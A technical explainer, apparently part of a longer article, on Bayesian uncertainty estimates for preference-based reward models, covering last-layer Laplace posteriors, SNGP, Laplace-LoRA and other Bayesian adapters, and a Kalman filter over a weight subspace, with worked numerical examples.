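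The Gaussian approximation can be accurate for the final layer even with very little data. In the earlier example of three wins out of three with a standard normal prior on the gap, the Laplace approximation has mean 0.88 and standard deviation 0.79, while numerical integration gives 0.92 and 0.80 for the exact posterior. They differ slightly because three wins make a large negative gap very unlikely but leave a large positive one plausible, and a symmetric Gaussian can't represent that.

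With 4,096 features, $H$ has 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes. Hahami and colleagues point out that after a single inversion of $H$, computing a response's score and its uncertainty takes one pass through the network plus about $d^2$ multiplications for $d$ features.

$\lambda$ must represent the same prior strength in the fit and in the Hessian. Training code usually averages the loss over comparisons, while $H$ sums over them. In *RewardUQ*, the fit minimises the average loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, but the Hessian adds $\lambda I$ to a sum. Taken literally, these formulas make the prior in the fit $n$ times as strong as the prior in the Hessian, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

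### Uncertainty about a reward and about a gap

A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, so the variances follow directly:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r(z)] = z^\top H^{-1} z, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[r(z) - r(z')] = (z-z')^\top H^{-1} (z-z').$$

Suppose a model has two features and $\lambda = 1$. Its data are 20 comparisons between responses that differ by (1, 0), each with $w = 0.2$. That value corresponds to a predicted win probability of 0.72, roughly what 15 or 16 wins out of 20 would produce. Then

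$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 + 20 \times 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For another pair that differs by (1, 0), the standard deviation of the reward gap is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. For a pair that differs by (0, 1), it is still 1, as under the prior, because none of the compared pairs differed in the second feature.

Predicting an answer requires averaging the logistic curve over the Gaussian gap. This integral has no closed form, but the logistic curve resembles a cumulative normal curve, $\sigma(t) \approx \Phi(t\sqrt{\pi/8})$, for which the average is known. If the gap has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the resulting probit-style correction is

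$$P(A \succ B \mid D) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

For a new pair whose features differ by (1.56, 0.72), the MAP weights of about (0.96, 0) give a mean reward gap of 1.5. The gap's variance is about 1, half of which comes from the untested feature. The MAP estimate alone predicts a win with probability 0.82, and correcting for the variance lowers this to 0.78. Numerical integration also gives 0.78. The correction moves predictions towards one half but never past it, so it changes the reward model's confidence but not which response it scores higher or its test-set accuracy.

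Real embeddings of two responses to the same prompt are similar in many ways because the network processes the prompt both times. Suppose a third feature describes the subject of the prompt and equals 3 for both responses. This feature cancels in every $\delta_i$, so the comparisons give no information about its weight, and the weight keeps its prior variance of 1.

| Quantity | Embedding or difference | Variance | Standard deviation |
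|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | (1, 0, 3) | 0.2 + 9 = 9.2 | 3.03 |
| Reward of B | (0, 0, 3) | 9 | 3.00 |
| Gap, A minus B | (1, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.45 |

The 9 behaves like the undetermined constants described earlier: more comparisons don't reduce it, and it cancels in the gap.

This distorts any method that uses the uncertainty of individual rewards. To find the largest plausible gap, *RewardUQ* subtracts the lowest plausible reward of B from the highest plausible reward of A. With bounds one standard deviation above and below each reward, this allows the gap to vary by 3.03 + 3.00 = 6.03 in either direction, although its true standard deviation is 0.45. Subtracting each response's standard deviation from its reward would instead lower A and B by nearly the same amount, so it would hardly affect the choice between them.

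*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) sums the outer products of the individual embeddings, for both winners and losers, instead of those of the differences. After the 20 comparisons of A and B, this formula gives A's reward a standard deviation of 0.22, before a scaling constant, instead of 3.03. The standard deviation is smaller because the shared feature appeared in all 40 embeddings, even though the comparisons gave no information about its weight. It measures how familiar a text is, which may be useful, but it isn't the posterior uncertainty of the reward. When Zhang and colleagues train a policy, they subtract the reward of reference responses, such as good answers written by people, so the pessimistic reward does depend on feature differences.

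Many reinforcement learning algorithms for language models already work with differences. They score several responses to a prompt and subtract the average reward, which gives each response's advantage. The algorithm makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how far the final weights would have to move to reverse that sign. If $A_j$ is the advantage of response $j$ and $\bar z$ the average embedding, the distance is

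$$\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert z_j - \bar z \rVert}.$$

Responses with a small distance have less influence on the policy. The method needs no training data, but it treats tested and untested directions alike. Dividing by $\sqrt{(z_j - \bar z)^\top H^{-1} (z_j - \bar z)}$ instead would express the advantage in posterior standard deviations. On summarisation and instruction-following tasks, the simple version had the highest win rate in most settings, as judged by a larger reward model.

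### Leaving out the factor w

Every $w_i$ depends on the MAP estimate, so a new answer changes all the terms in $H$. When answers keep arriving, one has to rebuild the matrix from all the data after each update. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) use the full Hessian in their theoretical algorithm but drop the factor in the practical one:

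$$V = \sum_i \delta_i \delta_i^\top + \lambda I.$$

A new comparison now adds one term and leaves the others alone. The inverse can also be updated directly, without inverting $V$ again:

$$V_{\text{new}}^{-1} = V^{-1} - \frac{V^{-1}\delta\,\delta^\top V^{-1}}{1 + \delta^\top V^{-1} \delta}.$$

$V$ doesn't depend on the annotators' answers, so you can use it to calculate how much a set of questions would reduce the uncertainty before asking them. *RewardUQ* uses the same shortcut.

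The shortcut makes the posterior too narrow. In the two-feature example, $V$ has diagonal entries 21 and 1, so the standard deviation along (1, 0) is 0.22 instead of 0.45. The correct formula would need 100 comparisons, not 20, to reach 0.22. Since $w$ is at most 1/4, the shortcut gives each comparison at least four times its correct weight. Where the data outweigh the prior, this makes the standard deviation too small by a factor of at least 2, and by a factor of 4.7 if the typical gap is 3.

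Multiplying all the standard deviations by a constant can't fully correct this, because the factor $w$ varies between comparisons. Suppose 20 comparisons test the first feature on nearly equal responses ($w = 0.25$) and 40 test the second on very unequal ones ($w = 0.045$). The diagonal entries of $H$ are 6 and 2.8, so the second feature's weight is more uncertain. The diagonal entries of $V$ are 21 and 41, which make the first feature's weight look more uncertain, so an active learner using $V$ would ask more about the first feature when it should ask more about the second.

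Das and colleagues say the change doesn't affect their theoretical guarantee, though they don't give a separate proof for the practical version. The guarantee's proof converts between the two matrices, and this conversion can be loose because it depends on the largest value of $1/w$, which is 22 if gaps go up to 3 and 150 if they go up to 5. The uncertainty computed from $H$ can exceed the one from $V$ by a factor of up to the square root of this value, even after a matching increase in the prior term.

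Dropping $w$ saves little computation when the reward model is fitted only once. With 62,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, computing the full Hessian takes about a trillion multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in seconds. If answers arrive continually, setting every $w$ to 1/4 would keep the updates easy and distort the posterior less. In the first example, it gives a standard deviation of 0.41, close to the correct 0.45. *RewardUQ*'s two simplifications also have opposite effects, since dropping $w$ narrows its bounds and adding the uncertainties of two separate rewards widens them, so good calibration of the combined bounds wouldn't show that the underlying posterior is right.

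### Adding the posterior after ordinary training

Cercola and colleagues train the reward model as usual, then compute the Laplace approximation. They use the exact Hessian, which is feasible because their final layer has only about 512 parameters. They tested this on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with another reward model in place of the annotators.

In that experiment they also trained the network's last two layers, about 6 million parameters. The posterior covers fewer than one in 10,000 of the parameters that the comparisons changed. It treats the features as known, although they were learned from the same limited data as the final weights. Each round of training also changed the features, so a Hessian computed from the old embeddings no longer applied.

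After 1,400 comparisons, test accuracy was between 0.577 and 0.597, depending on how the method chose which pairs to compare. Ordinary training on randomly chosen pairs reached 0.561. A Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate can't improve the ranking by itself, so any benefit must come from the choice of pairs. The experiment didn't test whether the variances were the right size.

### Variational last layers

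Variational inference learns the posterior during training instead of adding it later. One chooses a family of distributions $q$ that is easy to sample from and adjusts its parameters to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[\log p(D \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

The first term favours weights that make the observed answers likely, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior. Unlike a Laplace approximation, $q$ doesn't have to be Gaussian, and the network can learn its features while $q$ is being fitted.

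Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) use this freedom in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. Their reward is still a weighted sum of features, but both the weights and the features must be non-negative. Both have Gamma priors, which favour values near zero, and Weibull distributions as approximate posteriors. All responses share the final weights, whose spread represents epistemic uncertainty. Each response has its own distribution over features, which Duan and colleagues interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. They also multiply the KL terms by an adjustable factor. Unless that factor is 1, the objective no longer targets the ordinary posterior, and a smaller factor generally makes $q$ narrower.

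With this method, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 comparisons reached 74.2% accuracy on held-out comparisons, up from 68.8% for an ordinary reward model. On the RewardBench test set, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 72.5%. On a test set in which the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12. The gain was much smaller for a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model, from 93.1% to 93.6% on RewardBench. These results suggest that the method makes rewards less dependent on superficial features, but they don't test whether the posterior's spread matches the model's errors.

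Training on this reward raised the average score over eight benchmarks by 7.5 points for one language model and 0.2 points for another, which is less than the paper reports. The paper gives the averages before training as 62.83 and 55.68, but the individual benchmark scores average 67.5 and 62.1. After training, the averages were 74.98 and 62.25. About two thirds of the 7.5-point gain comes from a single trivia benchmark.

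*VRM* (2026) also trains a reward model by variational inference, but its random variables are semantic features and weights on objectives such as safety, both specific to each input. The weight on safety should be higher, for example, when a prompt invites a harmful answer. Because these distributions each describe one prompt and response, they aren't a posterior over a shared final layer that narrows as comparisons accumulate.

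### A posterior over the preference probability

In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) put the distribution somewhere other than the last layer. Their in-context reward model takes a few example comparisons as input, along with the responses being scored. Its weights stay fixed, but different examples can change the standard it applies, such as by making it favour safety over helpfulness.

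The model represents its uncertainty with a Beta distribution over the probability $q$ that A beats B. This distribution is conjugate to win-or-lose data, meaning that the posterior is again a Beta distribution. Starting from the uniform Beta(1, 1), $a$ wins and $b$ losses give Beta(1 + $a$, 1 + $b$). The in-context model doesn't count repeated answers to one pair, though. It predicts the Beta distribution from two outputs per response, a utility $u$ and a confidence $s$:

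$$q \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\mu\tau,\ (1-\mu)\tau\big), \qquad \mu = \sigma(u_A - u_B),$$
$$\tau = \log(1+e^{s_A}) + \log(1+e^{s_B}) + 1.$$

The mean $\mu$ is the usual Bradley–Terry probability, and $\tau$ controls how tightly the distribution concentrates around it. Training maximises the expected log-probability of the annotator's answer minus $c$ times the KL divergence from the uniform distribution. Hong and colleagues prove that, for a single comparison, the best output is Beta(1 + 1/$c$, 1).

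If $c = 1$, this is the correct posterior after one win. But the preferred $c$ is much smaller, 0.1 divided by the number of example comparisons. With eight examples, the optimum is Beta(81, 1), as if the same pair had been compared 80 times with the same result. A real network won't reach this optimum everywhere, because similar pairs can have conflicting answers. Still, the target for $\tau$ depends on a training setting and the number of examples, not on how relevant the examples are to the pair. The Beta distributions also don't include covariance between pairs, so they can't show which question would reduce uncertainty about many others.

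On the RM-Bench test set, the model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model scored 70.2% without any examples, so most of this gain only brought the model level with a fixed one. The clearer benefit is that the examples can change the standard the model uses to score responses. When Hong and colleagues reversed the preferences in the examples, the model's rankings matched the reversed preferences on up to 89% of new pairs.

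They also reversed only a fraction of the examples and measured how closely the model's choices matched that fraction. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.26 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same in-context format, 0.25 for their model without the KL term, and 0.10 with it. The improvement thus comes from the KL term's pull towards the uniform distribution, not from the Beta distribution alone. This test shows that the model can follow mixed standards, but not whether $\tau$ is the right size.

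For reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues multiply each response's utility $u$ by $\log(1+e^s)$, where $s$ is its confidence. A policy trained with this reward solved 53.8% of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 51.4% for one trained with a Bradley–Terry reward. The product depends on the zero point of $u$, which comparisons don't determine. For example, if two responses have utilities 1 and 0.2 and confidence factors 1 and 3, the first has the higher product, but adding 5 to both utilities gives the second the higher product.

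### When unfamiliar text has familiar features

The main weakness of a last-layer posterior is that it represents a text only by its embedding $z$. Two texts with the same embedding get the same reward distribution, so an unfamiliar response can get the same variance as a familiar one. Feature sums in Bayesian REX have the same limitation. More training data can make this worse, because as $H$ grows, the variance at the familiar embedding shrinks for every response that shares it, including unfamiliar ones.

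Two responses can also have nearly the same embedding. In the two-feature example, if their embeddings differ by only (0.01, 0.01), the mean reward gap is about 0.01 and its standard deviation is 0.011. The model then predicts a probability of 0.50 with almost no epistemic uncertainty. It would produce the same output for two responses that thousands of comparisons had shown to be equally good.

This loss of distinctions is known as feature collapse. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) uses the term and applies a remedy to medical images. Ordinary training allows feature collapse because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on how well the features predict the recorded answers. A distinction that didn't matter in the training data can disappear without increasing the loss, even if it matters a great deal for the responses a policy produces later.

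Zhang and colleagues defend the restriction to the last layer by arguing that a language model learns general features from its large training corpus, while the final weights depend entirely on the preference data, so most of the uncertainty should be in those weights. They cite experiments in which retraining only the last layer made networks less reliant on misleading cues. Those experiments show that useful information often survives in the embedding, but a reliable variance also requires the embeddings of unfamiliar text to lie away from the directions that the comparisons have tested. Their argument is stronger for a frozen language model than for one whose features have been fine-tuned on preferences.

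### Features that preserve distance

The best-known remedy is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), described in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022). It changes the network in two ways.

The first change, spectral normalisation, limits how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. During training, the algorithm estimates the largest stretching factor of each weight matrix and rescales the matrix to keep that factor below a bound, typically 0.95. This prevents collapse in networks whose layers add their output to their input. If the added parts differ by at most 95% of the original distance, at least 5% of that distance remains after the layer. The guarantee weakens in deep networks, since two such layers could still reduce a distance to 0.25% of its original value.

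The second change passes the embedding through many cosine functions with fixed random coefficients before the final weights. The output is still linear in the final weights, so the same Hessian formula applies. These random features approximate a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which nearby inputs have similar outputs. Far from all the training embeddings, the variance returns to its prior level in every direction, whereas with a plain linear layer it can stay small along a direction that many comparisons have tested.

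According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), SNGP matches an ensemble's calibration and its detection of unfamiliar inputs while using close to the compute of one network. The original tests covered images, genomic sequences and the intent behind conversational requests. Language models pose an additional problem because they use attention layers, which combine information from different words. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) points out that standard attention can stretch distances without limit, so the argument for distance preservation fails.

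Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) nevertheless tried SNGP on preferences in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their network reads both responses together and outputs the reward gap directly, which removes the undetermined constant in single rewards. But comparing four responses in both orders takes 12 passes through the network, instead of the four needed to score each response separately. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 6,766 comparisons, then computed the Hessian in one more pass over the data, keeping the factor $w$. Accuracy was almost the same with SNGP as without it, at 87.3% against 87.7% on RewardBench and 68.0% against 68.7% on RM-Bench.

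Average uncertainty was higher on both of these test sets than on data like the training set, and the reward model was wrong more often on pairs with higher uncertainty. Xu and colleagues used the uncertainty to decide which pairs to send to DeepSeek-R1, a slower but more accurate language model. Sending the most uncertain 44% of RM-Bench pairs raised accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when they sent the same number at random.

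So the variance contained useful information about errors, but it is unclear why. Xu and colleagues applied spectral normalisation to the linear output layer in the network's transformer blocks, the repeated units that contain the attention layers. This does not constrain the attention step, so the network could still map different texts to similar embeddings. They compared their method with random selection but not with an ordinary Laplace approximation on the same embeddings. The improvement could therefore come from the posterior on the final weights, with little or no help from distance preservation.

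## How can the posterior cover more of the network than its last layer?

A last-layer posterior treats the network's features as known, although training on comparisons usually changes them too. Two methods extend the uncertainty to earlier layers without a covariance for every pair of weights. Laplace-LoRA puts a Gaussian over small additions to a language model's weight matrices. The subspace filter of Zhou and Biyik lets all the weights of a small network vary, but only along 200 directions.

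### Why adapters make the problem smaller

Training all the weights of a large language model is expensive, so engineers often freeze them and train a LoRA adapter instead. The adapter changes a weight matrix $W_0$ to

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are matrices, not responses. If $W_0$ is 4,096 × 4,096, a rank-8 adapter has an 8 × 4,096 matrix $A$, which reduces the layer's input to eight numbers, and a 4,096 × 8 matrix $B$, which expands them back to 4,096. Together they have 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model's behaviour.

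Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* and tested it on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They report roughly 6 million adapter weights. A covariance matrix for these weights would have $3.6 \times 10^{13}$ entries, over a million times fewer than one for the whole model, but it would still need 144 terabytes of storage.

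### Compressing the curvature

Laplace-LoRA begins once ordinary training has finished. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the reward of response $x$, which lists how fast the reward changes as each adapter weight changes. For comparison $i$, let $d_i$ be the winner's gradient minus the loser's. For a Bradley–Terry reward model, the covariance is then

$$\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad F = \sum_i w_i\, d_i d_i^\top, \qquad w_i = p_i(1-p_i).$$

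This is the last-layer formula with gradients in place of embeddings. The gradient with respect to the final weights is the embedding, so the last-layer posterior is a special case. $F$ is the Fisher information. Unlike the exact Hessian of a deep network, it can't have negative curvature, so $\Sigma$ always exists.

To avoid storing $F$ in full, Yang and colleagues ignore correlations between different adapter matrices and compress the block for each one. Suppose a matrix receives the input $u$, and $v$ is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to its output. The gradient for the whole matrix is then $vu^\top$, and its contribution to the Fisher information is $(uu^\top) \otimes (vv^\top)$. The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. The Kronecker-factored approximation averages the two factors separately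 over the data and then combines them:

$$F_{\text{block}} \approx N\; \overline{uu^\top} \otimes \overline{vv^\top}.$$

This approximation would be exact if inputs and output gradients were independent. For the matrix $A$ above, it replaces a block of 1.07 billion entries with two factors, one with 16.8 million entries and the other with 64.

The larger factor is still as big as $W_0$, so storing it in full would cancel the memory savings of using an adapter. Yang and colleagues therefore keep only about ten directions of it. Their algorithm adds each new vector to the ten stored ones, uses a singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the ten perpendicular directions that best summarise them all, and discards the rest, so it never builds the full factor. Storing the larger factor now takes 40,960 numbers, and computing a variance requires inverting only an 80 × 80 matrix.

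As a result, the data can narrow the posterior in at most 80 of the 32,768 dimensions of $A$. The variance in every other direction stays at its prior value, $1/\lambda$. Discarding directions therefore makes the posterior too wide, and the reported uncertainty depends heavily on $\lambda$. A simpler approximation that keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix didn't consistently improve calibration, so the correlations between weights matter.

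### Why the predictions are linear

One could sample adapter weights from this Gaussian and run the network with each sample. Laplace-LoRA instead approximates the reward by a straight line around the trained weights $\hat\theta$:

$$r_\theta(x) \approx r_{\hat\theta}(x) + g(x)^\top(\theta - \hat\theta).$$

The reward is then Gaussian, with the ordinary score as its mean, and the variances are

$$\mathrm{Var}[r(x)] = g(x)^\top \Sigma\, g(x), \qquad \mathrm{Var}[r(x) - r(x')] = \big(g(x)-g(x')\big)^\top \Sigma\, \big(g(x)-g(x')\big).$$

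Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which linearising the network worked better than sampling the weights. The Fisher information is the exact curvature for the linearised model, so $\Sigma$ describes the uncertainty of that model and may not suit the original network.

The smallest possible adapter shows how sampling can fail. Let $a$ and $b$ be single numbers, and let the reward of some response be their product $ab$. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ changes nothing, so the data can determine only the product. Suppose training ends at $a = b = 1$, the prior precision is 1, and the data contribute 50 to every entry of the Fisher matrix:

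$$F + \lambda I = \begin{pmatrix} 51 & 50 \\ 50 & 51 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient of $ab$ at this point is (1, 1), so the linearised reward has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.14. Sampling weights from the Gaussian gives a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.72. The Gaussian is wide in the direction that raises $a$ and lowers $b$ by the same amount, because small moves in that direction barely change the product. But a sample far out in that direction, such as $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, has a reward of 0 instead of 1. The linear approximation does not capture this change because the gradient has no component in that direction.

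Linearised prediction can also help with unfamiliar text that has a familiar embedding. Two responses with the same final embedding can have different activations in earlier layers, and therefore different gradients and variances. The difference in variance may be small, though, because the gradients in those layers are small if later layers barely respond to their activations. Computing the variance requires a backward pass through the network for every response, which a last-layer posterior doesn't need.

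*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model with 70 million parameters and penalised uncertain responses in best-of-n sampling. The penalty uses the variance of a single response's reward, which can include uncertainty about the additive constant that comparisons don't determine.

### Choosing the prior precision

Laplace-LoRA can choose $\lambda$ without setting aside any data. It maximises the model evidence, the probability of the training answers averaged over the prior. If $P$ is the number of adapter weights, the Laplace approximation to its logarithm is, apart from a constant,

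$$\log p(D \mid \hat\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{P}{2}\log\lambda - \frac{1}{2}\log\det(F + \lambda I).$$

A large $\lambda$ makes the trained weights improbable under the prior, while a small $\lambda$ spreads the prior over many weight settings that fit the data badly. The last two terms cancel in directions that the data don't constrain. With $\hat\theta$ held fixed, the best $\lambda$ is the effective number of directions that the data constrain, divided by $\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2$.

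Two details weaken this argument. Yang and colleagues trained the adapters without weight decay, so $\lambda$ affects only the covariance, and $\hat\theta$ is not the MAP estimate for the chosen $\lambda$. Also, $A$ starts at random values, so part of $\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2$ reflects the initialisation rather than the data. The alternative is to choose the $\lambda$ that gives the best predictions on a separate validation set.

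### The original calibration results

Yang and colleagues tested Laplace-LoRA on six sets of commonsense questions with fixed answer options. They measured expected calibration error by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The table gives this error in percentage points for five of the six sets. "Last layer" means a posterior over only the output layer's adapter. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's output scores by one number fitted on validation data.

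| Task | Ordinary training | Last layer, evidence | All adapters, evidence | Temperature scaling | Last layer, validation | All adapters, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 31.2 | 22.8 | 2.1 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 7.8 |
| Winogrande, medium | 23.0 | 22.6 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.4 | 11.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 16.1 | 15.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
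| BoolQ | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

When $\lambda$ was set using the evidence, a posterior over all the adapters did far better than one over the last layer. The ordinary model was badly overconfident. On the small Winogrande set, which has two options per question, its average log loss was 3.15, whereas random guessing gives 0.69. Laplace-LoRA reduced the loss to 0.60 with almost the same accuracy.

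Most of the advantage over the last-layer posterior disappeared when $\lambda$ was chosen using validation data. The comparison isn't exact, because the two halves of the table use different training checkpoints, but it suggests that the last-layer posterior did poorly at first largely because choosing $\lambda$ by the evidence had given it a bad value. All of these tasks have correct answers, so the results don't show how well the method measures uncertainty about a reward.

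### Later Bayesian adapters

*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) learns the uncertainty during training. It gives every entry of $A$ its own mean and variance, draws a random $A$ at each training step, and adjusts the means and variances by variational inference. It doesn't randomize $B$, because randomness in both matrices made training unstable. The variances add about 40% to the number of trained parameters, and each prediction is an average over ten samples of $A$.

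BLoB's tests also showed that Laplace-LoRA can be unreliable. Using the same training settings for every task, Wang and colleagues measured a calibration error on ARC-Easy of 33.3 points for Laplace-LoRA, 13.1 for ordinary training and 3.6 for BLoB. Laplace-LoRA's accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 86.6% for the trained weights it started from. Since its Gaussian is centred on those weights, the drop suggests that the variances were far too large. On the small Winogrande set, however, Laplace-LoRA had the lowest calibration error, 4.2 points compared with 9.4 for BLoB.

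Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, add noise to a finished adapter without further training. They search for the largest noise level that changes the loss on a reference dataset by no more than 0.3%. On college chemistry questions, which differ from those used in training, this reduced the calibration error from 32.5 to 14.6 points. They prove that, under certain conditions, the search is equivalent to variational inference with some weight on the KL term. But a fixed tolerance doesn't guarantee the weight that Bayes' rule requires, so the noise may not shrink as it should when data accumulate.

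Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of random quantities in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*. They insert a short random vector $s$ between the two adapter matrices, so that $\Delta W = B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A$. A rank-8 adapter then has only eight random numbers. Their method, ScalaBL, adds about 1,000 parameters to a 7-billion-parameter model, and they also ran it on a 32-billion-parameter model.

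Methods from 2026 make the adapter distribution more flexible. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) base *Bayesian-LoRA* on an approximation to Gaussian processes and report up to 84% lower calibration error, with about 1.2 times the computation to train. In *BaLoRA*, Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026) let the noise depend on the input, which also improved accuracy. BaLoRA's uncertainty estimates tracked the model's errors more closely than those of an ensemble of adapters when predicting an electronic property of porous materials. *BaRA* (2026) adjusts the adapter's rank for each input.

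Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found smaller benefits in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a broader comparison of seven uncertainty methods on language and vision-language models. Temperature scaling was about as well calibrated as BLoB and Training-Free Bayesianization on a standard question set. The Bayesian methods helped most when training data were scarce, and the results of all methods converged as the data grew. Laplace-LoRA was inconsistent and used far more memory than the others at prediction time. The 1–5% overhead reported in the original Laplace-LoRA paper is for fitting the posterior and excludes prediction.

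Temperature scaling is a strong alternative for calibration, but it can't replace a posterior over rewards because it shrinks every reward gap by the same factor. Two pairs with the same predicted gap get the same preference probability, even if the training data cover only one of them.

### A Kalman filter in 200 directions

All of these adapter methods, as described, fit a fixed dataset. Zhou and Biyik designed their method for answers that arrive one at a time. Their main experiments use a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, which has about 5,400 weights if each state has 17 numbers.

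They first train the network on eight comparisons for 420 steps of stochastic gradient descent. They drop the first 20 weight settings and keep every second one after that, which leaves 200. An SVD finds perpendicular directions that span these settings, and the columns of a matrix $P$ store them. Any network in the subspace then has weights

$$\theta = \theta_* + Pc,$$

where $\theta_*$ is the last setting from training and $c$ contains 200 coordinates. Since 200 settings span at most 200 directions, the SVD discards nothing here. The idea is that the directions in which training moves the weights are also the useful ones for later learning. Replacing ordinary gradient descent with Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, gave poor results, perhaps because the weights then varied too little. Random directions worked about as well when there were enough of them,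 and they don't require any initial comparisons.

The posterior over $c$ is a Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $C$. It starts at mean zero with variance 0.07 in each direction. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements, updates it after each answer. Let $y$ be 1 if the annotator prefers clip $x$ to clip $x'$ and 0 otherwise. With all rewards and gradients evaluated at the current mean, the update is

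$$C^- = C + qI, \qquad p = \sigma\big(r(x) - r(x')\big), \qquad h = p(1-p)\,\nabla_c\big[r(x) - r(x')\big],$$

$$s = h^\top C^- h + \rho, \qquad k = \frac{C^- h}{s},$$

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + k\,(y - p), \qquad C_{\text{new}} = C^- - s\,kk^\top.$$

- $q$ is 0.0001. It slightly widens the posterior before each answer, which keeps the filter able to learn.
- $p$ is the predicted probability that $x$ wins, and $h$ is how fast that probability changes with each coordinate.
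- $s$ is the expected squared size of the surprise $y - p$. Its first term comes from uncertainty about the reward, and its second, $\rho$, from noise in the answer.
- $k$, the Kalman gain, determines how far each coordinate moves. Coordinates move further if they are uncertain and affect the prediction.
- The last equation narrows the posterior in the direction that the answer tested.

Zhou and Biyik treat the two clips' winning probabilities as separate measurements, each with noise variance 0.07. Because the probabilities add up to one, this is equivalent to $\rho = 0.035$ in the equations above.

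That value gives most answers too much weight. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even pair and falls to 0.035 only when one clip wins about 96% of the time. Suppose the rewards are linear in $c$ and the reward gap has mean 0 and variance 5 before the first answer. The exact posterior variance after one answer is 3.0, whereas the equations above give 0.50. Zhou and Biyik recompute $p$ and $h$ around the new estimate, linearising five times in total, which raises the variance to about 1.9. They tuned the noise settings by experiment and found the method sensitive to all of them, but the filter was well calibrated in their tests.

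### Why the filter can forget its data

The filter can delete each comparison after updating on the answer. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of separate answers, so the posterior after 59 answers serves as the prior for the 60th. Its mean and covariance summarise everything the filter has learned. Earlier answers reduced the variance in the directions they tested, so a new answer moves the mean less in those directions. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't track this variance, so it can overwrite what it learned earlier unless it trains on the old data again.

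The summary would be exact if the predictions were linear and the noise Gaussian. Here, each answer's contribution depends on the slope $h$ computed when the answer arrived. The filter can't correct that slope if the mean later moves far, so the order of the answers can affect the result.

The filter took 12 minutes for 60 answers, or 12 seconds per answer, including choosing the questions. A Laplace approximation over the whole network took 355 minutes because it retrained on all the data every time. When Zhou and Biyik cut the other methods' training to match the filter's computing budget, those based on gradient descent no longer fitted the preferences.

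A Gaussian has only one peak, so if two quite different reward functions fit the answers, the filter can't represent both without also giving high probability to the functions between them. Zhou and Biyik therefore designed the method for a single annotator. They also tried it on answers from many people, and suggest that it predicted poorly because those people had several distinct sets of preferences. But the ensemble also did poorly, even though its members can settle on different peaks. A more basic problem is that every method they tested assumes one reward function for everyone. A posterior with several peaks isn't enough to represent annotators who disagree, because that requires several reward functions at once.

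### Comparison with a last-layer posterior

The table compares typical configurations. The Laplace-LoRA column is based on rank-8 adapters on 64 matrices of size 4,096 × 4,096, with ten directions kept for each large factor.

| | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace-LoRA | Subspace filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the example | 4,096 features | 4.2 million adapter weights | 5,400 weights, 200 directions |
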